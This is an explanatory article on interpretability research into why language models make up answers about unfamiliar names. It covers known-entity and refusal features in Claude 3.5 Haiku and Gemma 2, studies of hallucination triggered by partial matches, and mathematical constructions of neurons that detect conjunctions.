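Quirke and colleagues tried to remove weak activations by training features that could only be 0 or 1. On average, these binary features were easier to interpret. But more of them fired extremely often, in one case on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. When the researchers gave more weight to features that fired more often, the binary features lost their advantage. The researchers suspect that the information from the weak activations had moved into the very frequent features. In the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary features remained easier to interpret after this weighting, but this result came from only one training run.

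A feature can also make errors despite a high interpretability score. One of the all-or-nothing features scored perfectly as a detector of words related to searching but didn't fire on several instances of these words. The scoring method missed this because it compared texts that activated the feature with random texts that didn't, and random texts rarely mention searching. The same method could give a perfect score to a "Michael Jordan" feature that also fires on "Michael Duncan", because random text would almost never contain that name.

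## Does summed evidence explain why models treat unknown names as known?

Summed evidence could explain some of these errors, but the best-documented made-up answers have other causes. A model may guess an answer about a name even though its features mark that name as unfamiliar, or it may correctly recognise a person but lack the requested fact. Summed evidence explains an error only if a unit for known names fires on an unknown name because parts of that name are familiar.

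In work published in 2025, two teams using different methods found units for known names, or known-entity features, in different models. Both showed that changing these features can change whether the model answers or refuses.

### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A language model first learns to continue text, and a plausible guess is often the best continuation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and the model continued with "pickleball". It had no information about anyone by that name, but a sentence like this usually continues with a sport. When a user in a chat asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a sports figure called Michael Batkin. Developers train chat models to avoid such guesses, so the researchers looked for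 the features that produced the refusal.

They found a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant lacks information or corrects a user's assumption. Features that respond to almost any chat activate this group, so it seems to be on by default. "Unfamiliar name" features activate it further. Those features receive input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names, which suggests that they are also on by default whenever a name appears. Features for sport push the model to name a sport, but for Michael Batkin the push towards an apology is stronger.

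When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate known-entity features and similar "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "basketball".

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how little recognition this may take. Suppose a known-entity signal k runs from 0 for a stranger to 1 for Michael Jordan. The "unfamiliar name" signal is 1 − k, and a "can't answer" unit computes

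ReLU(1 + (1 − k) − 2k) = ReLU(2 − 3k)

The unit outputs 2 for a stranger's name and 0 once k reaches two thirds. If the features for sport push towards an answer with strength 1, the model answers once k exceeds one third. A partial match could therefore trigger an answer while activating the known-entity features much less strongly than a famous name does.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to name a paper by a particular researcher. The model refused for Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, and none of the "known answer" features was active. For the better-known Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several known-entity and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan.

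The researchers then changed the features' activations directly.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Boost known-entity and "known answer" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | The model sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Boost "unfamiliar name" features | No refusal |
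| A paper by Josh Batson | Boost "known answer" features | The model makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress known-entity and "known answer" features | The model eventually refuses |

Most of these results fit the proposed circuit, but the third doesn't. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

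### Known-entity features in Gemma 2

Ferrando and colleagues searched more systematically for known-entity features in the 2 and 9 billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. Some labels may be wrong, because a model can guess facts correctly about an unknown player or fail on the few facts tested about a known one.

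For each sparse autoencoder feature, they measured activity on the last token of the name and computed

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find a general feature instead of one for, say, famous films, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top one. They excluded features active on more than 2% of ordinary tokens. They found the best feature for unknown names the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

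The scores rose through the early layers of the smaller model, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. By that depth, the model may already have combined the parts of a name, as Pythia does, so we can't conclude from the swap argument that a known-entity feature there must accept mixtures.

Some of the examples are partial matches. The feature for unknown names was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which each differ by one word from a famous title (the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine"). A unit that only counted familiar words would probably have treated both as known. However, a few chosen examples can't show how often models treat near misses as known.

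The researchers next tested whether the features affect refusals in the chat version of the model. When they asked for the birth date of Wilson Brown, a made-up player, the model replied that it did not have access to that information. After they boosted the known-entity feature, it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. When they boosted the feature for unknown names and asked where the basketball star LeBron James was born, the model declined to answer.

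The researchers repeated the test on 100 questions about unknown items. Boosting the unknown-name feature produced almost 100% refusals for all four types of item. Boosting the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. Refusals fell much more when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction. These effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

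In the smaller Gemma model, then, the signal for unfamiliar names seems to account for most of the effect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, boosting "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan. The two results are hard to compare because the models, features and sizes of the changes all differ.

The Gemma features also affect how the model retrieves facts. The attention heads that move facts to the end of the prompt attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Boosting the known-entity feature increased this attention, and boosting the unknown-name feature reduced it. False recognition might therefore do harm in two ways, by weakening the refusal and by helping the model retrieve facts linked to parts of the name.

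### Three routes to a made-up answer

The same wrong answer can arise in three ways, which differ in what the known-entity features do.

| Route | Known-entity features | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False recognition | On for an unknown name | Partial evidence crosses the threshold | "Michael Duncan", if the model takes him for someone it knows (hypothetical) |
| Missing fact | On for a known name | The model recognises the person but lacks the requested fact | Andrej Karpathy's paper |
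| Plain guess | Off | The model answers anyway | Michael Batkin and pickleball |

In the Karpathy case, the model correctly recognised a real name, but it treated recognition of the person as knowledge of his papers. The error was therefore not a failure to compute AND. A stricter name detector would not help, because it should also accept "Andrej Karpathy".

To avoid this error, the model needs a separate signal for whether it has the fact. There is some evidence of such a signal in an earlier Gemma chat model, where Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was typically more active before wrong answers. In random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, it was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The feature also responds to text about undisclosed information. The wrong answers could include guesses about unknown names as well as about known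 names for which the model lacked the fact.

The experiments on Michael Batkin, Josh Batson and Wilson Brown induced false recognition artificially. They show that the model could make up an answer if an unknown name activated known-entity features strongly enough. But none of these names activated them that strongly without intervention.

The content of a made-up answer may help show whether it came from a partial match or a plain guess. When Lindsey and colleagues boosted general features for known people, Claude named a random sport for Michael Batkin. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, describes boosting features specific to Michael Jordan instead, at twice their usual strength. The probability of "basketball" for Michael Batkin rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most likely answer. If partial matches work like this without boosting, the made-up answers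 they produce should often be facts about a known person who shares part of the name. Plain guesses would match that person's facts only by chance.

### How familiar parts could add up to a known name

Even if an early layer has a fairly strict feature for each person, the model could falsely recognize a name when it combines these features into a general signal for "known". Suppose "Michael Duncan" activates the features for Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and Tim Duncan at 0.4 each, while each person's correct full name activates the matching feature at 1.5. If a known-entity unit adds up all person-specific features and has a threshold of 1, it receives 1.2 and fires, even though the name doesn't fully match anyone.

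This would happen most easily with names that many famous people share. Michael Batkin and Wilson Brown are mild evidence against a very loose version of the rule, since both models refused even though "Michael", "Wilson" and "Brown" are all common names. The example also depends on the person-specific features activating slightly on partial matches. If each feature were exactly zero on every name except its own person's, the total for an unknown name would be zero too.

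### Partial matches in wrong answers

The best evidence that partial matches cause made-up answers concerns the answers themselves, and says little about recognition. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, trace wrong answers to subsequences, which are sets of tokens that appear in the prompt in a given order but not necessarily next to each other. They define the association between a subsequence and an output as

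association = log(probability of the output if the subsequence is present / overall probability of the output)

If the subsequences are independent, the log-probability of an output is its overall log-probability plus all the associations. This is similar to adding weights of evidence in Bayes' rule.

In one of their examples, a prompt describes a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". The right answer is Elvis Crespo, but the model Olmo-7B may continue with Elton John, who is English. If "Elton John" has an overall probability of 0.1%, "singer" multiplies it by 10 and "El" multiplies it by 20, the result is 20%. A strict test of the birthplace would reduce this to zero, while a weak negative association might only halve it to 10%. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely because he wrote songs for that film, even though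 the sentence gives no reason to choose him.

To find which subsequences matter, Sun and colleagues kept part of a prompt, replaced the rest in several ways, and measured how often the same false output returned. When they kept half of the prompt, the false output returned on average 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% in Olmo-7B. The best older method for choosing which tokens to keep achieved 19.8% and 27.5%. Even with three quarters of the tokens replaced at random, the false output returned more than 20% of the time.

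In one case, the input was a link to a research paper instead of a name. GPT-4o named a different and much more famous paper, which introduced the Adam training method. It often gave the same answer when only fragments of the link remained and the other text was nonsense. This looks like a partial match that the model treated as complete. But GPT-4o may instead have inferred only that the link led to a paper from a certain period, and guessed a famous one.

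The associations partly reflect the training data. For Olmo-7B, whose training data are public, Sun and colleagues calculated how often documents containing a triggering subsequence also contain the false output. This frequency correlated (0.72) with how reliably the trigger reproduced the output.

These results show that incomplete evidence can be enough to produce a wrong answer, but not that the model adds up evidence from separate words. The formula counts "Michael Jordan" as a subsequence alongside "Michael" and "Jordan", so it can also describe a model that tests for the full name. It also assumes that subsequences are independent, which can't be exactly true of a full name and the words in it. Sun and colleagues also report that a single subsequence often dominates, in which case the model does little adding.

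*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from descriptions of real scientists. Each of the 2,925 descriptions fits two similar scientists, except for one fact that rules out one of them. Models from four companies chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the highest error rate was 3.4%.

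The models often had the decisive fact but still chose the wrong name. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 699 errors, and for 61% of them it correctly answered two separate questions about that fact. The wrong scientist matched most of the description, so these errors resemble a partial match that passes even though one condition fails. However, the models had to choose between two names, which doesn't require either name to cross a threshold.

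Hu and colleagues also tested whether a bias toward famous names explains the errors, measuring fame by the page views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia article. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. Fame alone therefore doesn't explain the errors, and the researchers suspect specific associations, such as those between a scientist and an award or institution. Because both candidates are always real, this finding doesn't show whether familiar name parts can make an unknown name seem known.

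### Tests with names that don't exist

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that tests whether models refuse to answer questions about things that don't exist. In the paper's example, a model describes the collection of novels at Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong.

An answer like this shows that the model acts as if the name were real, but not why. The familiar words "story" and "house" may have activated known-entity features. Or the model may have represented the name as unfamiliar and still described a typical bookstore. Researchers can't tell false recognition from guessing by the rate of such answers unless they also measure the features or vary the parts of the names.

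Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both activations and answers in four Polish chat models called Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names for each of four categories, which were athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each prompt asked who or what the name was and requested a one-sentence answer.

A linear classifier trained on the activation vectors correctly ranked a random pair of one famous and one invented name 99–100% of the time, even in the smallest model. A simpler measure, which needs no training and uses only how concentrated the activity is among the neurons, was correct 95–100% of the time. It separated famous from obscure real names just as well, so strange spellings alone don't explain the result.

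The models nevertheless gave only two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 responses about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented ones. The made-up answers look mostly like guesses, since the activations distinguished the unfamiliar names from the famous ones. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but it didn't rule them out. With the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused in all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones.

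Bielik also shows how often models can lack facts about famous people. Under a strict standard, the smallest model got all five attempts right for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19. Some failures came from truncated answers, but small models mostly identified the athlete correctly and then invented achievements. A typical error was crediting the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won.

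This is evidence against false recognition as the usual cause of made-up answers, but false recognition could still cause some of them. The 42 famous and 42 invented names form 1,764 pairs. If one invented name ranked above 18 famous ones and every other pair were in the right order, the score would still be 99%. Brzezinka also screened the invented names for confusability, which may have removed the ones most likely to cross the threshold by coincidence. Finally, a classifier can find information in the activations that the model's own refusal circuit doesn't use.

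*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) looks at which facts made-up names bring up inside the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2. The method subtracts the activation vector for one prompt from the vector for a closely matched prompt, then lists the vocabulary tokens that best fit the difference. When the vector for the made-up "Ludvig von Vogelkirche" was subtracted from the vector for the inventor Nikola Tesla, the list included "alternating" and "electric". When the subtraction was reversed, the list contained only pieces of the made-up name, such as "Vog" and "von". The model still credited Vogelkirche with the first practical electric motor.

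The results were similar for Marie Curie and an invented "Helena Brandström", and they held when the real and invented names had the same number of tokens. If the invented names had activated memories of people with similar names, facts about those people might have appeared in the lists. None did, which is consistent with the model simply guessing from the rest of the sentence. But the study used only a few hand-picked pairs, and Tuomi warns that a fact can be present too weakly for the method to detect. Names as unusual as "Vogelkirche" are also unlikely to partially match anyone famous.

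How often a model makes up an answer also varies with the relation it is asked about, such as the country of a landmark or the chief executive of a company. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 relations, using 200 questions about made-up subjects for each. The models made up answers more often for relations that are close to linear. In a linear relation, the same matrix and constant vector convert the representation of any subject into roughly the representation of its answer. The correlation between linearity and the rate of made-up answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84.

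Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation makes it easy to produce a plausible answer for any subject. For example, one model placed the made-up "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. The models could do this without mistaking the subject for a known one, so this explanation suggests that they were simply guessing. However, the kinds of names differed between relations, and some may have looked more familiar than others. The correlation remained when the researchers controlled separately for length and for ratings of how real the names seemed, but they didn't test the proposed mechanism directly.

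### What kind of names would settle the question?

The false names in these studies were mostly unsuited to testing partial matches.

| Study | Names |
|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | "Michael Batkin" and a lesser-known researcher |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Items whose facts the model got wrong, plus a few made-up examples |
| Brzezinka | Invented Polish names, screened for confusability |
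| Tuomi | A few invented names, most of them unusual |
| Lu and colleagues | Names assembled from fixed sets of tokens |
| Hu and colleagues | Real scientists only |

None of these studies isolates the effect of recombining the parts of known names. Google DeepMind compared athletes' names with mixtures of those names in Pythia, but it measured the overall strength of the layers' outputs rather than known-entity features or refusals.

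A direct test would compare "Michael Jordan" with "Michael Duncan", "Michael Batkin" and a name with no familiar parts. If the model recognizes names by adding up evidence from their parts, the known-entity features should receive much more input from "Michael Duncan" than from "Michael Batkin", and the model should refuse less often for "Michael Duncan". If the features instead require the full name, they would stay off for all three unknown names. The test should use each name part equally often in real and mixed names.

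Researchers would also need to check the mixed names, because many belong to real people. "Michael Duncan" is close to the name of the actor Michael Clarke Duncan, so a model that recognises it may be matching it to the actor despite the missing middle name. They could detect this by checking whether the made-up facts concern the actor or one of the two basketball players.

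## How can a network build a stricter detector?

A strict detector stays off whenever a required cue is missing or weak, however strong the other cues are. If it accepts several names, it should also reject mixtures of them. Some constructions meet only one of these requirements, and every construction has a drawback, such as extra neurons, missed names or a need for very precise cues.

### Detecting one name

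The table compares six detectors for Michael Jordan on the same inputs. The numbers in brackets are the first-name and surname cues. All the detectors except the product pass their result through ReLU.

| Detector | Michael Jordan, clear (1, 1) | Michael Jordan, faint (0.7, 0.7) | Michael Phelps, exaggerated first name (1.4, 0) | Michael Gordon (1, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sum: first + last − 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
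| Higher threshold, larger weights: 2 × first + 2 × last − 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Original sum, with the output squared | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Veto: first + last − 1 − 2 × rival surname | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Original sum of rounded cues | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Product: first × last | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.7 |

As before, a threshold high enough to reject the exaggerated Michael Phelps also rejects the faint Michael Jordan. Larger weights keep the output for a clear Michael Jordan at 1, but they don't change this trade-off.

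Squaring the output leaves the threshold where it was but shrinks the response to inputs that barely cross it. The Nemotron-3 architecture, which *Training nGPT* (2026) adopts, does this by using a squared ReLU instead of SwiGLU. Squaring still can't separate the faint Michael Jordan from the exaggerated Michael Phelps, because both produce the same sum.

The veto adds cues for rival surnames, such as "Phelps" or "Gordon", with negative weights large enough to cancel any support from the first name. Claude's "known answer" features inhibit refusals in a similar way. The veto would even separate "Michelle Gordon" from a faint Michael Jordan, which no function of the two original cues can do. However, the network needs a negative weight for every rival surname, and a surname it hasn't learned has no effect. Interference can also trigger the veto by mistake. If the cue for "Phelps" reads 0.3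 when the name is absent, it subtracts 0.6, which is enough to switch the unit off for the faint Michael Jordan.

Rounding cleans up each cue before the network adds them. The version in the table replaces a cue x with

ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

This is 0 for cues up to 0.25 and 1 for cues of 0.75 or more, with a straight line in between. An exaggerated first name therefore counts as 1 and can't make up for a missing surname. But "Gordon" also moves closer to a full match, from 0.7 to 0.9.

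Rounding requires an extra layer with two neurons for each cue. Hänni and colleagues use a kind of rounding to stop errors from building up in deep networks, which doubles the number of layers. Rounding also requires a clear gap between present and absent cues. They prove that if the gap can be arbitrarily small, then for some pairs of cues, no MLP layer can make the AND separable with a threshold, even though a threshold can separate each cue by itself.

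### Accepting many names with two units

The simplest way to reject mixtures is to use one neuron for each known name. ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) and ReLU(Tim + Duncan − 1) both output 0 for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A later unit can add the two outputs and accept only the real players. This takes k neurons for k names, and each neuron can still fire when one cue is missing if the other is unusually strong.

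A veto within a single unit doesn't solve the mixture problem, because the swap argument also applies to negative weights. But if no two people share a first name or a surname, two additive units and an AND are enough for any number of people. As before, person i's first name scores i and their surname scores −i, so first name i with surname j scores i − j. Unit A tests whether i − j is greater than −0.5, and unit B tests whether j − i is greater than −0.5. Both tests pass only if i equals j.

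| Name | i − j | Unit A | Unit B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Duncan (2, 2) | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tim Jordan (2, 1) | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Michael Williams (1, 3) | −2 | No | Yes | No |

Each unit accepts half of the mixtures, and the halves don't overlap.

The AND needs yes-or-no answers from the two units. With ReLU, they would output 0.5 each for Tim Duncan, for a total of 1, but 1.5 and 0 for Tim Jordan, so adding the outputs would favour the mixture. One solution is to detect mismatches instead:

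ReLU(1 − ReLU(i − j) − ReLU(j − i))

For a real name, both inner terms are 0 and the output is 1. For a mixture, one of them is at least 1 and the output is 0, so the detector rejects mixtures without needing a list of rivals.

The construction saves neurons but needs precise scores. The difference between a real name and the nearest mixture is always 1, while the scores range from 1 to k. If the network must fit the scores between 0 and 1, neighbouring scores differ by 1/(k − 1), which is about 0.0007 for 1,500 people.

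Interference makes this much harder. Suppose there are 100 people, and an unrelated feature overlaps with the direction of each first name and surname by 0.02 or −0.02 at random. If the unit's weights are the sum of all the name directions, each multiplied by its score, this one feature typically shifts the total by about 16. Centring the scores on zero reduces the shift to about 8, still far more than the 0.5 that separates a real name from the threshold. Better weights could cancel some of the interference, but not all of it if the model has many more features than dimensions.

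Shared names can also make the units accept an unknown name. If Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps are both known, "Jordan" and "Phelps" need the same number as "Michael". If Barbara Jordan is known too, "Barbara" also needs that number, so the units accept "Barbara Phelps". Avoiding this requires different scores, and complicated sets of names can require more than two units.

### Giving each name its own code

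A network can also spread the detection over many neurons, so that each full name produces its own pattern of activity. Even neurons with random weights can do this. Suppose each neuron has no bias and a randomly chosen weight of 1 or −1 for each of "Michael" and "Jordan", with the four combinations equally common. A later unit adds the outputs of neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others.

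| Weights for Michael and Jordan | Output for both | Output for Michael alone | Output for Jordan alone | Later unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Adds |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Subtracts |
| −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Subtracts |
| −1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Adds |
| Combined total | 2 | 0 | 0 | |

Half of the combined total is exactly the AND. Hänni and colleagues prove a similar result for normally distributed weights, which applies to every pair of features at once if only a few features are active at a time. The noise from other active features is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, so halving it takes four times as many neurons.

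In the networks Newgas trained, the later layer also adds the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the rest. Training produced this solution, in which pairs share neurons, even when there were enough neurons to give every pair its own.

Finding an AND in a layer's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that a classifier could find the same AND in a random layer, so researchers also need to show that later computations depend on it.

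Hash-and-lookup uses such patterns as codes. Google DeepMind tested this idea in Pythia and found it at most partly true. In an idealised version, each full name has a random code of n entries, each 1 or −1, and even names that share a part have unrelated codes. A lookup unit's weights are the sum of the codes of all the names it should accept. When one of those names appears, its own code adds n to the unit's total, and the other codes add only noise.

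With 100 accepted names, 2,500 entries and a threshold of 1,250, the unit wrongly accepts about 61 of the 9,900 mixtures on average. A single additive unit that accepts all 100 names must wrongly accept at least 4,950 of those mixtures. With 10,000 entries and a threshold of 5,000, false alarms almost disappear.

This is wasteful for 100 names, since 100 separate neurons could recognise them. But many lookup units can share the same code. If 1,000 lookup units each recognise a different group of 100 people, these units and 10,000 code neurons can handle 100,000 people. Real codes would be less efficient, because names that share a part tend to produce similar patterns after a single layer.

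The savings can also be smaller than a formula suggests. In one of Hänni and colleagues' constructions, the number of neurons needed grows only with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. Shi and colleagues calculate that this term is about 25 billion for a million features. Using one neuron for each pair of features would take about 500 billion neurons.

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues built an MLP that looks up facts through a short code. One part converts each input into a code whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of facts, F, and another converts the code into the answer. The number of parameters grows in proportion to F log F, which matches the theoretical minimum. The method guarantees the right answer for stored inputs, but that doesn't mean the MLP will stay off for unfamiliar ones.

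They also found a trade-off between storing more facts and making them easy to use. Transformers had more trouble using MLPs whose outputs could change sharply when the input changed slightly. A strict detector may face the same problem, because it has to respond very differently to similar names.

### Multiplying two sums

Many current models have a way to multiply cues built into their MLP layers. In a gated linear unit, or GLU, each neuron has two lists of input weights, p and w, and computes

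output = (p · x) × f(w · x)

The factor f(w · x) is called the gate, because the output is zero whenever the gate is zero. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* lists the main versions. The unit is a ReGLU if f is ReLU, a GEGLU if f is GELU, and a SwiGLU if f is Swish, which multiplies z by the logistic function of z. A bilinear layer leaves out f and multiplies the two sums. Because of the extra list of weights, a gated layer has only two thirds as many neurons as a plain layer with the same number of parameters.

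If one sum reads the first name and the other the surname, a bilinear unit computes first × last. This is an exact AND for cues of 0 and 1, without any threshold. It seems natural that a product would also be stricter than a sum for graded cues, but the opposite is true when both cues lie between 0 and 1. The difference between them is

first × last − (first + last − 1) = (1 − first) × (1 − last)

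For two cues x and y between 0 and 1, the sum x + y − 1 never exceeds the product xy, because the product minus the sum is (1 − x)(1 − y), which is never negative in that range. Two cues at 0.7 give 0.4 by the sum and 0.49 by the product. Two cues at 0.4 give −0.2 by the sum, which ReLU turns into 0, but 0.16 by the product.

The product is smaller only when one cue is above 1 and the other is below 1. It therefore prevents a strong cue from making up for an absent one, as in the exaggerated Michael Phelps example. It prevents this completely only if the absent cue is exactly 0. If interference raises the absent cue to 0.2, a strong cue of 5 still gives a product of 1.

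A gated unit can also respond by mistake when both cues are negative. In a forum post, loganriggs notes that the unit's output is positive when its two factors have the same sign. A bilinear detector for Michael Jordan thus gives the same output when both cues are −0.7 as when both are 0.7. With SwiGLU, the output is about 0.16 for the negative cues and 0.33 for the positive ones, so the false match is weaker but still there.

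The same property lets one bilinear unit solve the problem that defeated a single additive unit:

(Michael − Tim) × (Jordan − Duncan)

The product (Michael − Tim) × (Jordan − Duncan), where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, is 1 × 1 = 1 for Michael Jordan and (−1) × (−1) = 1 for Tim Duncan. It is −1 for the mixtures Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Some products are positive for mixtures too. For example, (Michael + Tim) × (Jordan + Duncan) is 1 for all four names.

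For k people with no names in common, one gated unit can combine the tests of units A and B:

(i − j + 0.5) × (j − i + 0.5) = 0.25 − (i − j)²

This is 0.25 for every real name and at most −0.75 for every mixture. SwiGLU, with the first factor as the gate, also gives a positive output only for real names.

| i − j | Name | Bilinear output | SwiGLU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Mixture | −3.75 | −0.68 |
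| −1 | Mixture | −0.75 | −0.28 |
| 0 | Real | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 1 | Mixture | −0.75 | −0.61 |
| 2 | Mixture | −3.75 | −3.47 |

The gated unit replaces several neurons but needs equally precise scores. Its output can also be very negative. With ten people, combining the first name of person 1 with the surname of person 10 gives −80.75 in the bilinear version. The layer would then subtract a large amount along the unit's output direction, unless another unit cancelled this.

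### Do trained models use gates to detect conjunctions?

There is some evidence that networks do build stricter detectors, but the widespread use of gated layers doesn't add to it. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* attributes the advantage of gated layers mainly to faster training. In its experiments, which included GPT-2, gating had little effect on the gap between performance on training data and on new data. In *Training nGPT*, the training losses with SwiGLU and squared ReLU differed by only about 1%.

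A better approach is to compare the two directions each neuron reads. If they are the same, the neuron can't be testing for two different cues. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, did this for 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found that the two directions were nearly perpendicular in most neurons. This makes conjunctions possible but doesn't show that the neurons compute them, since two random directions in such a large space would be nearly perpendicular too.

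The researchers also studied six neurons from the last layers of OLMo-7B. Three of them used both directions to check for the same concept, which the researchers call double checking. For example, one neuron promoted the word "well" when both directions indicated that the model was already predicting it, as after "Oh". Another neuron came closer to combining different conditions, because it promoted "when" if the model was predicting time-related words but not yet "when" itself.

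Double checking a cue could still make a detector stricter. If the gate blocks negative values, a neuron in two dimensions that reads the same direction twice responds positively to half of the plane. If it reads two perpendicular directions, it responds positively to only a quarter. An unrelated feature then has to overlap with both directions to cause a false alarm. But this improves the detection of one cue and doesn't test whether two different cues are present. The examples were also chosen because they seemed easy to interpret.

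*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of a conjunction, in a small six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple children's stories. One of the model's features is active on words such as "not" and "never" and changes the expected next word from negative to positive. Its strongest inputs are features for negation and features for negative sentiment. The weights that multiply one type by the other are large, while the weights that multiply features of the same type are negligible. The feature therefore activates only when both types are present, as in an AND.

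The layer does this with two squares, using the identity

a × b = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

If only sentiment or only negation is present, the squares are equal and cancel out. If both are present, the first square dominates. An approximation using only the two most important squares correlated at 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, so it doesn't show how common such conjunctions are. This analysis also doesn't work on most deployed models, because their gates apply a non-linear function before the multiplication.

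*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports gated neurons in Llama 2 7B whose two input directions are almost the same. These neurons roughly square a single reading, which produces extremely large activations on a few tokens. They are the opposite of a strict detector for two cues, because one strong reading is enough to activate them, and squaring makes their response even stronger.

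## When would training produce a stricter detector?

Training favours a stricter detector only if partial matches are common enough, and firing on them raises the loss enough, to outweigh the benefit of using the same neurons for something else. Several constructions avoid firing on a partial match like "Michael Duncan", but training puts little pressure on a network to learn one if the mistake rarely raises the loss.

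### What the examples leave open

Gradient descent, the basic method of training a network, repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of error. Suppose it trains a single unit on only two kinds of input. The right answer is "yes" for "Michael Jordan", which has both cues, (1, 1), and "no" for the other names, which have neither, (0, 0).

Many boundaries separate these two points. The widest-margin boundary is the one farthest from the nearest example on either side. Here it is x₁ + x₂ = 1, halfway between the points and 0.71 from each. This is also the boundary of the original neuron, ReLU(first + last − 1). Michael Phelps at (1, 0) and Alexis Jordan at (0, 1) both lie exactly on it, so even slight noise can make the neuron fire on either name.

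A hard negative is a training example that contains some of the required cues but whose right answer is "no". Adding Michael Phelps and Alexis Jordan as hard negatives moves the widest-margin boundary to x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 and halves the margin. The unit also needs larger weights. The table compares the smallest weights that make the pre-activation at least 1 on every "yes" example and at most −1 on every "no" example.

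| Training examples | Weights | Bias | Boundary | Margin | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues (yes), neither cue (no) | 1 and 1 | −1 | x₁ + x₂ = 1 | 0.71 | 2 |
| The same, plus first name only (no) | 0 and 2 | −1 | x₂ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 4 |
| The same, plus surname only (no) | 2 and 2 | −3 | x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 | 0.35 | 8 |

In the middle row, the data include other people called Michael but nobody else called Jordan, so the unit ignores the first name and fires on every Jordan. Training on a hard negative makes the unit require the cue that example lacks, so a strict detector needs hard negatives for each cue.

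With n cues, the widest-margin boundary between inputs with all the cues and inputs with none is at n/2, so a unit with ten cues would fire whenever six or more are present. If the data also include every input that lacks exactly one cue, the boundary moves to n − ½. The margin becomes n times smaller, and the sum of squared weights rises from 4/n to 4n, a factor of n², or 100 for ten cues.

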